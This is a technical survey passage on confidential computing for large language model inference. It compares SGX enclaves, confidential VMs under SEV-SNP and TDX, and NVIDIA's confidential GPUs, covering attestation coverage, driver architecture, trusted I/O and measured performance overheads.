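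Encryption does not stop the operator from replacing the whole disk with an older copy. The copy would decrypt correctly and might contain an inference server with a flaw that the company has since fixed. Misono and colleagues suggest using a trusted remote service to keep track of the latest version, but the company would have to build that too. It could instead give every release a new key, which would protect its software but not data that change.

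### What each measurement proves

The company releases its key on the strength of a measurement, so it has to know what the measurement covers.

| Setup | What attestation covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gramine in SGX | The library OS, the manifest and every file with a hash in it | Files that the manifest allows without a hash |
| SEV-SNP, ordinary boot | The guest firmware | Kernel, initrd, boot parameters and disk |
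| SEV-SNP, measured direct boot | Firmware, kernel, initrd and boot parameters | Files on disk |
| TDX with runtime registers | Firmware, kernel, initrd and boot parameters | Files on disk, unless the guest measures them too |
| Either confidential VM, with a hash of the disk in the boot parameters | All of the above and every file on that disk | Other disks |

In an ordinary SEV-SNP boot, the launch digest covers the firmware but not the initrd, so the operator could swap in an initrd that forwards the disk key. The digest would still match, the processor would sign a genuine report, and the company's server would hand over the key. The company needs measured direct boot, or something equivalent, for its check to detect the swap. On TDX, it has to compare the runtime registers as well as MRTD.

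Once the measurement covers the initrd, an encrypted disk may be enough for a company that built the disk itself. Only that company had the key, so it knows what the disk contains. Other parties can't check the contents. For instance, if a model developer supplies the weights and a separate firm builds and runs the server, the developer sees a measurement of the firmware, kernel and initrd but can't tell from it whether the server software on the encrypted disk sends the weights elsewhere.

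An engineer can close this gap by using a fixed disk image that the kernel verifies. Linux's dm-verity feature hashes every block of a read-only disk, then hashes those hashes, and so on up to a single root hash. If the engineer puts the root hash in the boot parameters, the measurement depends on every file on the disk, and the kernel rejects any block that the host has altered. If the build always gives identical output, the developer can rebuild the image from its published inputs and check that the result has the same hash.

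A fixed and verified VM image gives roughly the same guarantee as a Gramine manifest. In both cases the hardware measures only the software loaded at launch, which then checks the remaining files. But Gramine refuses to open files that the manifest does not list, so its user has to decide about every file, and an incomplete manifest usually makes the program fail. An engineer who skips verification in a confidential VM gets no such warning, because the server still runs and attestation still succeeds.

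Verifying the disk with a single hash is still less work in one respect than writing a manifest, because the engineer does not have to find out which files PyTorch opens. But the hash also covers everything else in the Ubuntu image, including programs the server never uses, so a security update to any of them changes the measurement.

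## NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and why SGX enclaves cannot use them

Companies usually run a model with 70 billion parameters on GPUs because they multiply matrices much faster than a processor can. The weights must be decrypted in the GPU's own memory before it can compute on them. On an ordinary server the host can read this memory, even if the processor has a TEE. Red Hat (2026) lists the requirements for extending a TEE's protection to a GPU: the GPU must support confidential computing and have it switched on, the connection between processor and GPU must be secure, and the software in the TEE must attest the GPU before using it.

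NVIDIA's H100, from its Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU to offer all this. For the preceding generation, Ampere, NVIDIA had adapted hardware that stops decrypted films from leaving a graphics card, but this partial version kept data secret and left code unprotected. NVIDIA opened the H100's confidential mode to early users in July 2023 and made it generally available with version 12.4 of CUDA, its platform for GPU programs. NVIDIA's list of posts, *Confidential Compute*, has the announcement under 25 April 2024.

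The mode works only with a confidential VM, on either AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. In its 2023 talk *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, NVIDIA said it built on virtual machines because applications need no changes and the NVIDIA driver can run inside the TEE. The driver is the main reason enclaves cannot use the GPU.

### How an H100 joins a confidential virtual machine

NVIDIA has published only overviews of how its confidential GPUs work, and much of the software is closed. The most detailed account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which is based on traffic intercepted between the driver and GPU on a server with SEV-SNP and H100s, and on the parts of the driver that NVIDIA has made public. The paper uses NVIDIA's patents to fill some of the gaps.

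The host first hands the physical GPU over to the virtual machine. The NVIDIA driver in the guest kernel then brings it into a trustworthy state:

1. The driver places the GPU's firmware in shared memory, and a security processor on the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature before running it. The host could alter the firmware in shared memory, but the signature would then no longer match.
2. The driver and the GPU open a session with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry protocol for authenticating devices. Both sides end up with the same master secret. From it they derive 44 keys for different channels and purposes.
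3. The GPU closes itself to the host. A firewall blocks access over PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU, to most of the GPU's control registers and to the protected region that takes up most of its memory.
4. A verifier program in the guest fetches the GPU's certificates. It checks that they lead back to NVIDIA and asks an NVIDIA web service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. NVIDIA burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacture, so a counterfeit cannot pass this step.
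5. The verifier requests a signed attestation report and compares its measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware.
6. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready, and CUDA programs can run on it.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by acting as a malicious host. They read every position in the 16 MB window through which the host normally accesses the GPU's registers. In ordinary mode, about 8% of the positions returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned something else. NVIDIA does not document its registers, so nobody outside the company knows what all of these are. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them.

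The company with the 140 GB of weights now needs two stages of attestation. Its key server checks the virtual machine, and the verifier inside the virtual machine checks the GPU. The company can therefore trust the GPU only if it can trust the verifier. If the virtual machine's measurement covered only the guest firmware and the disk were unencrypted, the operator could replace the verifier with one that accepts any GPU.

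Once the company has released its key, the guest decrypts the weights into private memory. The GPU cannot read them there, so the CUDA driver encrypts them again with one of the session keys and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return by the reverse route. Each channel also counts its transfers, so the check fails if the host replays an old message.

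The GPU also restricts its own hardware. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, it can no longer access memory outside that region. The copy engines can, but they encrypt any data they move out. A program that an attacker got onto the GPU therefore could not simply write the weights to the bounce buffer in plaintext.

The CUDA component that moves weights is closed source, so Gu and colleagues inferred how that path works from the keys it requested and the encryption functions it called. They found no sign that weights cross in plaintext, but they rated the security of the path as unknown.

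### Why the driver shuts out enclaves

Suppose the company's engineer keeps the inference server in a Gramine enclave and adds an H100 to the machine. An enclave runs only in user mode, the processor's unprivileged level. NVIDIA's main driver has to map the GPU's registers, respond to its interrupts and control which memory the GPU can access, all jobs for a kernel. With SGX, the only kernel on the machine is the host's, so the driver runs in a kernel that the operator controls.

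That driver opens the session with the GPU, so the master secret and everything derived from it would be in host memory. The part of CUDA inside the enclave would have no keys of its own, since Gu and colleagues observed that it gets them from the kernel driver. The weights would still be encrypted as they crossed PCIe, which would stop a thief who had tapped the connection, but the operator would have the keys.

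Running the verifier in the enclave could prove that a genuine H100 in confidential mode was present, but it would not help much because the session would still terminate at the host's driver. A confidential VM avoids this problem because the same driver code runs in the guest kernel, where the host cannot read its memory.

SGX also stops devices from reading or writing enclave memory. This alone does not prevent an enclave from using the H100, which cannot reach a confidential VM's private memory either. Like a confidential VM, an enclave could put ciphertext in a bounce buffer in ordinary shared memory, but it has no trustworthy way to agree on the encryption key with the GPU.

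In principle, someone could move the secret part of the driver into the enclave and have the host relay messages. NVIDIA's published kernel module source code would help. But the driver also manages the GPU's memory and sends its firmware a stream of encrypted commands, and Gu and colleagues extracted encodings for 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit. Much of that logic would have to move too, with checks on every response from the host, and someone would have to repeat the work as NVIDIA changed its driver. The enclave would also then contain a large GPU driver, which would reduce SGX's size advantage.

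### What Gramine and Occlum can do with devices

A Linux program normally reaches a device through two system calls. It calls *mmap* to obtain memory that it shares with the device, and *ioctl* to send the device's driver a numbered request and a data structure whose layout depends on the request. Kuvaiskii, Kumar and Vij added general support for both calls to Gramine in *Computation offloading to hardware accelerators in Intel SGX and Gramine Library OS* (2022).

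Library OSes struggle with ioctl because each driver defines its own requests, and Linux has thousands. Kuvaiskii and colleagues therefore had the user describe the needed requests in the manifest, including the layout of each data structure. When the program makes such a request, Gramine copies the structure and any data it points to out of the enclave, makes the call on the host, and copies the results back. With 32 requests described this way, Intel's video-conversion software ran in an enclave and used a GPU at 95% of its normal throughput.

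The method suits AI software less well than video conversion, where the GPU did most of the work and there were few requests. Gramine has to decide whether memory belongs inside or outside the enclave when the program allocates it, but Kuvaiskii and colleagues had seen AI frameworks that allocate their data first and choose between processor and GPU later. These frameworks would need rewriting. A program can also hang if it waits for the GPU to change a field in a structure, because the GPU changes the copy outside the enclave while the program keeps reading the original.

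The larger problem is that the researchers explicitly chose not to protect data on its way to the device and left encryption to the application. Gramine still leaves this to the application. According to *Manifest syntax* in its current manual, device requests are off by default, and those that the user allows go straight to the untrusted host, which can read and change them. The manual recommends that in most cases the application encrypt or authenticate the contents with a key that it shares with the device. On an H100, that means relying on the driver in the host kernel, which agrees on keys with the GPU.

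An engineer who ignored the advice might still get PyTorch to work with an ordinary GPU under Gramine, after listing the GPU in the manifest as Gramine requires. The enclave would attest correctly and the company would release its key, but PyTorch would then copy the decrypted weights into memory that the operator can read.

Occlum supported only about ten simple ioctl requests in early 2022, and Kuvaiskii and colleagues knew of none that SCONE supported. Neither system let users add their own. Supporting more requests would let more programs run, but the GPU driver would still be outside the enclave.

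### Slalom, Graviton and HIX

Researchers tried to combine TEEs with GPUs for years before the H100. Slalom, which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh published in 2019, needed no new hardware. An SGX enclave controlled the neural network's computation and handed the compute-heavy linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights, to an untrusted GPU.

To hide the input *x* of a layer with weights *W*, the enclave adds a random vector *r* and sends the GPU only the sum. The GPU returns *W(x + r)*, and the enclave removes the disguise:

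*W(x + r) − Wr = Wx*

The arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a prime, so the sum reveals nothing about *x*. The enclave also has to know that the GPU multiplied correctly. It picks a secret random vector *s* and computes *sW* once in advance. For each claimed result *y*, it then tests whether

*s · y = (sW) · x*

This takes two short multiplications instead of the whole layer, and a wrong *y* almost never passes.

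The scheme protects the users' inputs, but the GPU needs *W* in plaintext, so the operator gets the weights. Those are what the company with the 70-billion-parameter model wants to protect. The enclave also needs a fresh *r* for every input, and calculating each *Wr* takes as much work as the layer itself, although the enclave can do it ahead of time. But attention layers in language models multiply two matrices that both depend on the user's prompt, so the enclave cannot prepare for those multiplications in advance.

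Graviton and HIX changed the hardware instead. Graviton (2018) modified the GPU's command processor so that the GPU would enforce isolation. Because NVIDIA's GPUs are proprietary, the design could be evaluated only by emulation. HIX (2019) left the GPU unchanged and modified the processor's side of the connection so that an enclave could contain the GPU driver and have exclusive control of the device, which SGX does not provide. But HIX did not protect PCIe or GPU memory against physical attacks, and only Intel could have built its changes into real processors.

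According to Gu and colleagues, the main obstacle is that outsiders cannot modify a commercial GPU. Some later systems therefore relied on software again. SAGE used an SGX enclave to verify the code on an unmodified GPU, and Honeycomb analysed GPU programs before letting them load.

NVIDIA could change its own hardware, and in the H100, as in Graviton, the GPU itself enforces isolation. NVIDIA then had little reason to support SGX enclaves as well. Its driver already ran in a guest kernel, while SGX would have required a new driver architecture, probably with Intel's cooperation, and customers would still have had to write manifests.

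### What the H100 leaves exposed

The H100 does not encrypt its memory. The memory chips sit in the same package as the GPU die, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to probe the wires between them. Gu and colleagues agree that such an attack would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. The package is still a weaker barrier than the memory encryption on the CPU side.

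NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, is a more practical concern for large models. Each H100 in the researchers' server had 80 GB of memory, so the 140 GB of weights need at least two, but NVIDIA's general release in 2024 supported only one GPU per confidential VM. The company could have fit the model on a single H100 by storing each weight in 8 bits, which takes 70 GB, though that would leave little room for anything else.

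NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which lets one virtual machine use several H100s. It encrypts traffic over PCIe but, for speed, not over NVLink. Someone who can intercept traffic on the NVLink connections or at the switches between them can read it and might alter it. When a server divides a model among GPUs, each GPU normally keeps its share of the weights and exchanges intermediate results with the others, so an eavesdropper would mostly see data derived from users' prompts. The weights would be at risk if the software copied them between GPUs, and enough intermediate results might also reveal something about the weights.

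Some information leaks on the encrypted route as well. Gu and colleagues dumped the shared memory and found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's firmware but leaves most of the surrounding bookkeeping data in plaintext. A host could see when the driver sends commands and might be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder them. The timing of larger transfers also reveals something about their size. The researchers found no exposure of weights and reported their findings to NVIDIA.

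A confidential GPU also adds NVIDIA's firmware, its driver and the closed parts of CUDA to the trusted computing base, which already includes the guest kernel and the distribution around it. The guest can fully configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine also controls the GPU, and the firewall against the host no longer helps.

According to NVIDIA, the Linux driver normally shuts down when no program is using the GPU. In confidential mode, this destroys the session keys, and the GPU cannot start a new session until a reset has wiped its memory. NVIDIA advises users to turn on a setting that keeps the driver loaded. Without it, a pause between two programs could force the server to reset the GPU and attest it again before reloading the weights.

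### Blackwell, TDX Connect and SEV-TIO

NVIDIA has extended the confidential mode to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and Oracle has published instructions for setting it up on a server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell to encrypt NVLink, which would protect data moving between GPUs, and to support trusted I/O, the general name for TDX Connect and SEV-TIO.

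Trusted I/O gives an attested device direct access to private memory, so a GPU would no longer need the bounce buffer. The guest's software would no longer have to encrypt data for the GPU, which currently slows transfers, and programmers would no longer have to work out which data needs protection. Trusted I/O relies on three protocols. SPDM authenticates the device, as it does now. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the PCIe connection in hardware. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), part of the PCI Express standard, governs how a virtual machine attaches and detaches a device.

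The processor side needs a trusted component to run these protocols because the host is untrusted. This component is the secure processor's firmware on AMD and the TDX module on Intel. It checks the device's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the guest, which decides whether to accept the device. If the guest accepts, the processor lets the device access the guest's private memory, and on Intel the TDX module controls which addresses it can reach. With trusted I/O, a GPU with malicious firmware could therefore reach into the guest's own memory, whereas with a bounce buffer it can misuse only what the guest has sent it.

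The processors, the GPU, the host kernel, the guest kernel and the GPU driver all have to support the feature before anyone can use it, and the software was still incomplete in mid-2026. According to Kernel Newbies' *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026*, that version of the kernel added PCIe link encryption. This is the earliest of four phases that Kardashevskiy (2026) set out when he posted further patches for SEV-TIO later that month:

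1. The host encrypts the PCIe connection.
2. The device locks its configuration, and the guest accepts it.
3. The device gains secure access to the guest's private memory.
4. The guest can check the device's certificates and measurements.

His patches covered the second phase. The GPU cannot bypass the bounce buffer until the third phase, and the company could not rely on the result without the fourth.

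Intel's code was further behind. A patch series posted to the Linux kernel mailing list in March 2026 implemented only link encryption for TDX Connect and described it as a prerequisite for assigning trusted devices. In June, the maintainers merged groundwork by Gao (2026) into the TDX development branch. It adds a small virtual device through which the host kernel will manage the feature.

GPU drivers did not yet support trusted I/O either. Gu and colleagues cite the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590, which list only encrypted transfers through the bounce buffer for both Hopper and Blackwell. Cloud providers can run their own patched kernels, as they did with confidential VMs, so some may offer trusted I/O before mainline Linux does. But a company that rents a confidential GPU in late 2026 should assume that its weights still pass through a bounce buffer, unless the provider can show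 otherwise.

### Whether a device standard could serve an enclave

TDISP is the obvious candidate, since it is a public standard and a device that supports it does not depend on one company's driver for its security. The device's part of the protocol might work with an enclave much as it does with a virtual machine, because the device has to prove its identity, lock its configuration and encrypt its traffic regardless of what kind of software uses it.

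On the processor side, *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, the request on the Linux kernel mailing list to merge the Linux 6.19 code, explains that a trusted component has to install the keys, although an ordinary driver could do so, because a confidential VM can later ask that component to certify the device. The request mentions implementations for SEV-TIO, TDX Connect and Arm's equivalent, all of which serve virtual machines.

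To extend this to SGX, Intel would have to let enclaves make the same query to a trusted component and let approved devices pass the check that currently allows only enclave code to access enclave pages. Both are processor changes, similar in purpose to those HIX proposed in 2019. Intel has meanwhile put its work on trusted devices into TDX.

Even then, a GPU would need a user-mode driver. Such drivers exist for some network cards, but NVIDIA would have to write one for its GPUs or let others do so. Keeping an inference server in an enclave would therefore require two manufacturers to redesign their products, whereas a confidential VM already provides the guest kernel that NVIDIA's existing driver needs.

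## Llama 2 inference measured in SGX, TDX and a confidential GPU

An enclave cannot use a confidential GPU, so it can compete with a confidential VM only on the processor. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues compared the two at ETH Zurich in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), using Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They also ran the smallest model on a confidential H100 and calculated each option's cost per token (a word fragment that a model reads or writes). Chrapek and colleagues had published a smaller version of the processor experiment with Intel's research arm in 2024.

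### Servers and set-ups

The ETH researchers used two servers with Intel's Emerald Rapids chips, the fifth generation of Xeon Scalable. One had two 32-core Xeon Gold 6530s, which list at $2,130 each, and the other had two 60-core Xeon Platinum 8580s, which list at $10,710 each. The chips support both SGX and TDX, so the researchers could compare the two on identical hardware. They also have Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), units that multiply matrix blocks of 16-bit (bfloat16) or 8-bit (int8) numbers. In a trial with the 7-billion-parameter model, Intel's extension for PyTorch, which uses AMX, was the fastest software. The inference server vLLM was 50% slower and Hugging Face's library was 100% slower, so the researchers used Intel's extension for the rest of the processor tests.

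They measured four set-ups:

- Linux on the bare machine, with no protection
- Gramine 1.7 in an SGX enclave on the bare machine
- an ordinary virtual machine
- a virtual machine under TDX

The ordinary virtual machine separates the cost of virtualization from the cost of TDX's protection.

The researchers chose Gramine over Occlum, which places more requirements on a program's format, and over SCONE, which is proprietary. They gave SGX the largest protected page cache the machine allowed. Even so, they found that a system call Gramine only partly implements can slow a program considerably. They judged TDX much easier to work with, especially for complex software.

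### On one socket the enclave kept up

Each prompt had 1,024 tokens and each answer 128. The researchers measured throughput with six prompts processed at once (a batch size of 6) and latency, the wait for the next token, with one. On a single socket, meaning one of the server's two processors and its memory, the overhead relative to the bare machine was 4.80 to 6.15% for Gramine-SGX and 5.51 to 10.68% for TDX. Both generated each word in less than the 200 milliseconds an average person takes to read one.

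SGX was slightly faster than TDX, mostly because it avoided virtualization. Even without any protection, an ordinary virtual machine ran 1.82 to 5.38% slower than the bare machine because it needs a second round of address translation. TDX added another 3.02 to 7.01% of overhead, about as much as SGX added to the bare machine.

A cloud customer would probably see an even smaller gap. Chrapek and colleagues noted in 2024 that most rented machines are already virtual, so virtualization slows the workload with or without a TEE. Azure's SGX-capable DCsv3 machines are also virtual, so an enclave there loses most of the advantage it had on the bare machine in Zurich.

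Llama 2 inference suited SGX because switching between an enclave and the host is slow, and a language model does little of it between reading a prompt and writing the answer. When Chrapek and colleagues traced a TDX run, they found that 99.9% of the time went into the model's repeated decoder blocks. The attention and linear layers, which move the most data, added the most overhead. The researchers concluded that memory encryption, which SGX and TDX both use, was a major cause of the slowdown.

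The overhead also depended on how much arithmetic the processor did for each byte it fetched. With 128-token prompts and 16-bit numbers, TDX's throughput loss on one socket fell to 2% at a batch size of 64. Longer prompts also reduced the overhead, up to about 2,048 tokens. Beyond that, the overhead rose again because the model's stored record of the conversation (the key-value cache) no longer fit in the processor's caches. AMX affected throughput far more than either TEE did. Without AMX, the 8-bit model under TDX lost up to 96% of its throughput because Intel's software had no fast alternative for 8-bit numbers.

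These results cover a narrow range of models. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and its largest version is small by 2026 standards. Five other models in the same study, including Llama 3 and Falcon, had 6 to 8 billion parameters and overheads of 3.1 to 13.1%. All of these models are dense, meaning they use every weight for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token and therefore access memory differently.

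Intel supplied hardware for the study, and several of its researchers gave feedback, including Mona Vij, a co-author of *Graphene-SGX*. Intel sells both SGX and TDX, so it had no obvious reason to favor either, but it did have an interest in both performing well. The study's configuration files are public, so others can repeat the tests. The same team's 2024 figures, from the same model of server, were nearly identical to the study's, at 4.58 to 6.55% for SGX and 5.83 to 11.14% for TDX. This shows that the result is stable, but it is not an independent check because the same team produced both sets of figures.

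### Why two sockets hurt SGX

Across both sockets, TDX's overhead rose to between 12.11 and 23.81%, and SGX's rose to as much as 230%. The 230% must refer to extra time, since speed cannot fall by more than 100%, so the enclave took up to 3.3 times as long as unprotected inference.

Each processor in a two-socket server has its own memory and reaches the other's over a slower link, an arrangement known as NUMA (non-uniform memory access). An operating system normally keeps data close to the threads that use it. SGX instead presented all the memory to the program as a single block, so the system could put all the data on one socket, making half of the threads fetch it over the link. The hardware encrypts and checks everything that crosses the link, which slows access further. The researchers looked for a workaround but could not get satisfactory speed from SGX on two sockets.

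TDX had a milder version of the same fault. The researchers told the hypervisor which socket should hold which memory, but its TDX driver did not follow the instructions. TDX also used 2 MB pages instead of the 1 GB pages the researchers had reserved, which they estimate added 3.19 to 5.20% overhead. The weights in the running example would fill only about 130 of the 1 GB pages, so the processor would have far fewer address translations to cache.

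Some of these faults are in software that Intel or others could fix. The tests used Linux releases from 2023 and 2024, before the mainline kernel could host TDX guests, so newer kernels may place memory better, but traffic between the sockets would still be encrypted.

The researchers report that the 70-billion-parameter model did not fit in the memory of one socket. Half of the server's 512 GiB should easily hold the 16-bit weights, and the researchers do not explain what used the rest. On two sockets, even TDX could not keep the model within 200 milliseconds per token. A company with a model this large would find an enclave much too slow and would have good reason to want a GPU, whichever TEE it preferred.

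### The H100 and the price of a token

The GPU tests ran on two machines rented from Azure, only one of them confidential. Each had an H100 with 94 GB of memory and virtual cores on an AMD processor. With the 7-billion-parameter model in vLLM, the confidential machine was 4.4 to 7.5% slower, and the slowdown shrank as batches and prompts grew. The researchers attribute the slowdown to encrypted transfers between processor and GPU and to delays in starting each task on the GPU.

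Since the GPU machines were rented, the baseline was an ordinary virtual machine, and the measured overhead excludes that of virtualization itself. It is therefore comparable to TDX's overhead of 3.02 to 7.01% over an ordinary virtual machine, and the two ranges are close. The researchers had no access to the host, so they could not check how Azure had configured it. The model's 14 GB of weights took up less than a sixth of the GPU's memory, and the tests do not show how a model that nearly fills it would perform.

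To compare prices, the researchers divided the hourly rent by the number of tokens produced in an hour:

cost per token = rent per hour ÷ tokens per hour

The cost estimate for the processor combined the speed of the study's own Platinum 8580 under TDX with Google Cloud's spot prices for the same type of machine with 128 GB of memory. Spot prices are discounted rates for spare capacity that the cloud provider can take back at short notice. The confidential GPU was much faster but much more expensive to rent. It cost up to 100% more per token at small batch sizes and the same at a batch size of 128.

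Longer prompts made the confidential GPU the less expensive option sooner. By the study's figures, if the company serves the 7-billion-parameter model to four users at a time, tokens that cost $100 under TDX would cost about $186 on the GPU. If every prompt doubled in length, work that costs $100 under TDX would cost about $90 on the GPU. The work in the model's attention layers grows with the square of the prompt's length, and the GPU had spare capacity for it.

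An older processor can be cheaper still. According to the paper, Sapphire Rapids machines rent for almost half as much as Emerald Rapids ones and are up to 40% slower. At half the price and 60% of the speed, each token costs 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83%, as much.

These prices date from 2025, and a service that has to stay online would probably pay regular rates instead. The study gives no prices for SGX. Its processor costs are for a small model with few users, a workload that leaves a GPU mostly idle. They are of little use to a company serving a 70-billion-parameter model to many customers.

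### Web servers, databases and smaller models

Coppolino, D'Antonio and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Evaluation of TEE technology Evolution*, compared TDX, AMD's SEV, Gramine and Occlum on ordinary software. Intel lent them a TDX server before any were on sale, and they also ran both library OSes and an unprotected baseline on it. For SEV, they rented an Azure machine with an older AMD processor. Every set-up had four virtual cores and 16 GB of memory.

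On PyTorch, Gramine beat TDX in all four tests, including image classification and the language model BERT, and Occlum roughly matched TDX. On TensorFlow, TDX sometimes ran faster than the unprotected baseline, which suggests some noise in the measurements. Gramine was slightly slower than TDX, and Occlum took up to six times as long.

The library OSes did worst on programs that handle many network requests. For the web server NGINX, the average overhead was 28.6% with TDX and 67.6% with Gramine. With NodeJS, which runs JavaScript on servers, both library OSes stalled after 500 requests, while the virtual machines handled thousands. Each request involves several system calls, and those that the library OS passes to the host are slow.

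The company's inference server spends nearly all its time on matrix operations, but it also has to receive prompts and send answers. Handling a few large requests at a time would suit an enclave, while handling thousands of short ones would start to resemble the NGINX test.

Coppolino and colleagues also compared Azure's rental prices. For any number of cores, SGX machines were the most expensive, followed by TDX, whose price they had to estimate, and then SEV. PyTorch cost about the same to run on SGX and TDX, but NGINX needed so many more cores on SGX that it was far more expensive there.

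Their AMD results are less reliable. They estimated from public benchmarks that the AMD chip was 40.7% slower than the Intel one and subtracted that figure from the gap they had measured, which left SEV about 22% behind TDX on Redis, an in-memory database. Because slowdowns multiply, dividing one factor by the other would have given a smaller gap. De Murtas and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each confidential VM with an ordinary one on the same machine. They also found TDX more efficient for computation, but SEV-SNP had lower overhead for I/O and attestation.

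### Newer GPUs in 2026

Several groups measured confidential GPUs in 2026, and most found larger losses than the ETH researchers had. The percentages are not all directly comparable because some papers calculate them differently.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a rented H100 on Google Cloud for Anonym, which Mozilla owns. In their tests, confidential mode reduced throughput by 15% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 30-billion-parameter model. They report these gaps as 17.7 and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, confidential speed. The time to the first token rose by 21.8 and 27.8%. They advise reserving 15 to 25% more capacity for confidential mode. They did not profile the system, so they cannot say which part caused the slowdown.

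Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) reported larger gaps in *EnclaveX* for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the H200, the H100's successor with more memory. The gaps were 62.8% at a batch size of 1 and 35.0% at 64. Their latency figures match these percentages only if they too divided the gap by the slower speed, and the losses would then be about 39% and 26% of the unprotected speed. They also ran a version of SCONE inside the confidential VM, and it added no measurable overhead.

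Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode ran matrix multiplication at 99.8% of normal speed but lost 13 to 27% of their throughput when serving language models. They traced the loss to the link between the virtual machine and the GPU. Inference software is designed to start many small data copies at once and keep working while they finish. In confidential mode the copies run one after another, each with a fixed delay, and the software has to wait.

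Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured that delay on a server with eight B200 GPUs and TDX. Sending the GPU one task took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, about 12 more. They then served a 9-billion-parameter model in vLLM with eight requests at a time, and throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Each step produces eight tokens, one per request, so the time per step was

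8 ÷ 1,772 = 4.51 ms without protection, and 8 ÷ 1,179 = 6.79 ms with it.

The difference is 2.28 milliseconds. In this setup, vLLM sends the GPU about 185 tasks per step, and a delay of 12 microseconds on each adds up to 2.2 milliseconds, which accounts for almost all of the difference.

Engineers can remove much of the delay in software by recording a sequence of GPU tasks and sending it as a single command, and by copying results back on a separate thread so the server does not have to wait. Unmodified SGLang, another inference server, lost 34 to 39% of its speed on one GPU. With these changes, a 72-billion-parameter model with compressed weights ran within 1% of its normal speed at up to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

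| Measurement | GPU | Throughput lost, relative to no protection |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15–17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | about 26–39% |
| Yin and Wang | Blackwell (RTX Pro 6000 and B300) | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard SGLang | one B200 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, modified SGLang | one B200 | under 1% for most loads |

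Several of these researchers work for companies that sell confidential computing: Asad and Grunseid for Confidential.ai, Yin and Wang for Phala, and some of the *EnclaveX* team for Scontain, which develops SCONE. The low overhead figures for modified software deserve the most caution, because a customer who installs a standard inference server will not get them. The choice of software can have a large effect on cost. At a fixed rent, a server that loses 39% of its throughput costs 64% more per token (1 ÷ 0.61), while one that loses 1% costs about 1% more.

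Using several GPUs adds further overhead. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, as Gu and colleagues had expected, and in Asad and Grunseid's tests this reduced the link's bandwidth by 10 to 18%. Serving a large mixture-of-experts model on all eight GPUs had an overhead of about 3% for long answers but 14% for short ones, and training had an overhead of 10 to 13%.

The company in the running example could avoid the NVLink overhead by using a single B200, which has about 183 GB of usable memory, enough for the 140 GB of weights and about 43 GB of working data. Loading the model would be slower, however. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second for large encrypted transfers, against 51.6 without encryption, so the weights would take 14 seconds to reach the GPU instead of about 3. In another test the encrypted rate was only 3.5 GB per second, which would make it 40 seconds. This delay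 would occur once each time the server starts, so it would matter mainly if the server often switched between models.

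## Gramine-TDX, a library OS turned into a guest kernel

A confidential VM can use a confidential GPU and runs most software unchanged, but it adds a complete Linux system to the trusted computing base. Some of Gramine's developers wanted to keep the hardware and drop Linux. *Gramine-TDX* (Kuvaiskii, Stavrakakis et al., 2024) turns the library OS into the guest kernel of a TDX virtual machine. The program still runs unmodified and the user still writes a manifest, but the processor now protects a whole virtual machine that contains only firmware, Gramine and one application.

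The team came from Intel and from universities in Edinburgh, Munich and Shanghai. Three of its six members also helped run the Gramine project, including Dmitrii Kuvaiskii, who had led the earlier work on device requests. Gramine's developers had already listed TDX support among their next goals in *Announcing Gramine production ready release!*, the Confidential Computing Consortium's announcement of version 1.0.

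### Old library, new kernel

Gramine has two parts. The upper part, the library OS, handles the program's system calls. The lower part, the backend, handles platform-specific tasks such as obtaining memory or reading a file. In an SGX enclave, the backend does this by leaving the enclave and calling the host kernel. The interface between the two parts is the same on every platform, so the researchers could keep the library OS, about 40,000 lines, and write only a new backend for TDX, about 17,000 lines of C.

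A virtual machine starts without an operating system, so the new backend has to do a kernel's work. It sets up page tables, switches between threads, handles interrupts and looks for devices. The researchers kept these parts as simple as they could. Each virtual address maps to the same physical address, threads take turns in a single queue, and one virtual processor handles every device interrupt. This makes the code slower but easier to review. Kuvaiskii and colleagues estimate that only 5,000 of the new lines could be vulnerable to a malicious host. About 2,000 of those are specific to TDX, and the rest do general jobs such as searching for devices.

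Gramine-TDX also adds a boundary between the program and the library OS, which Gramine lacks in an SGX enclave. Enclave code runs only in user mode, so the program and the library OS share one address space, and a bug in the program can overwrite the library OS. Under TDX, Gramine runs in kernel mode and the program in user mode, as on ordinary Linux. The Gramine-TDX threat model still excludes exploitable applications.

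### Files and connections handled by the host

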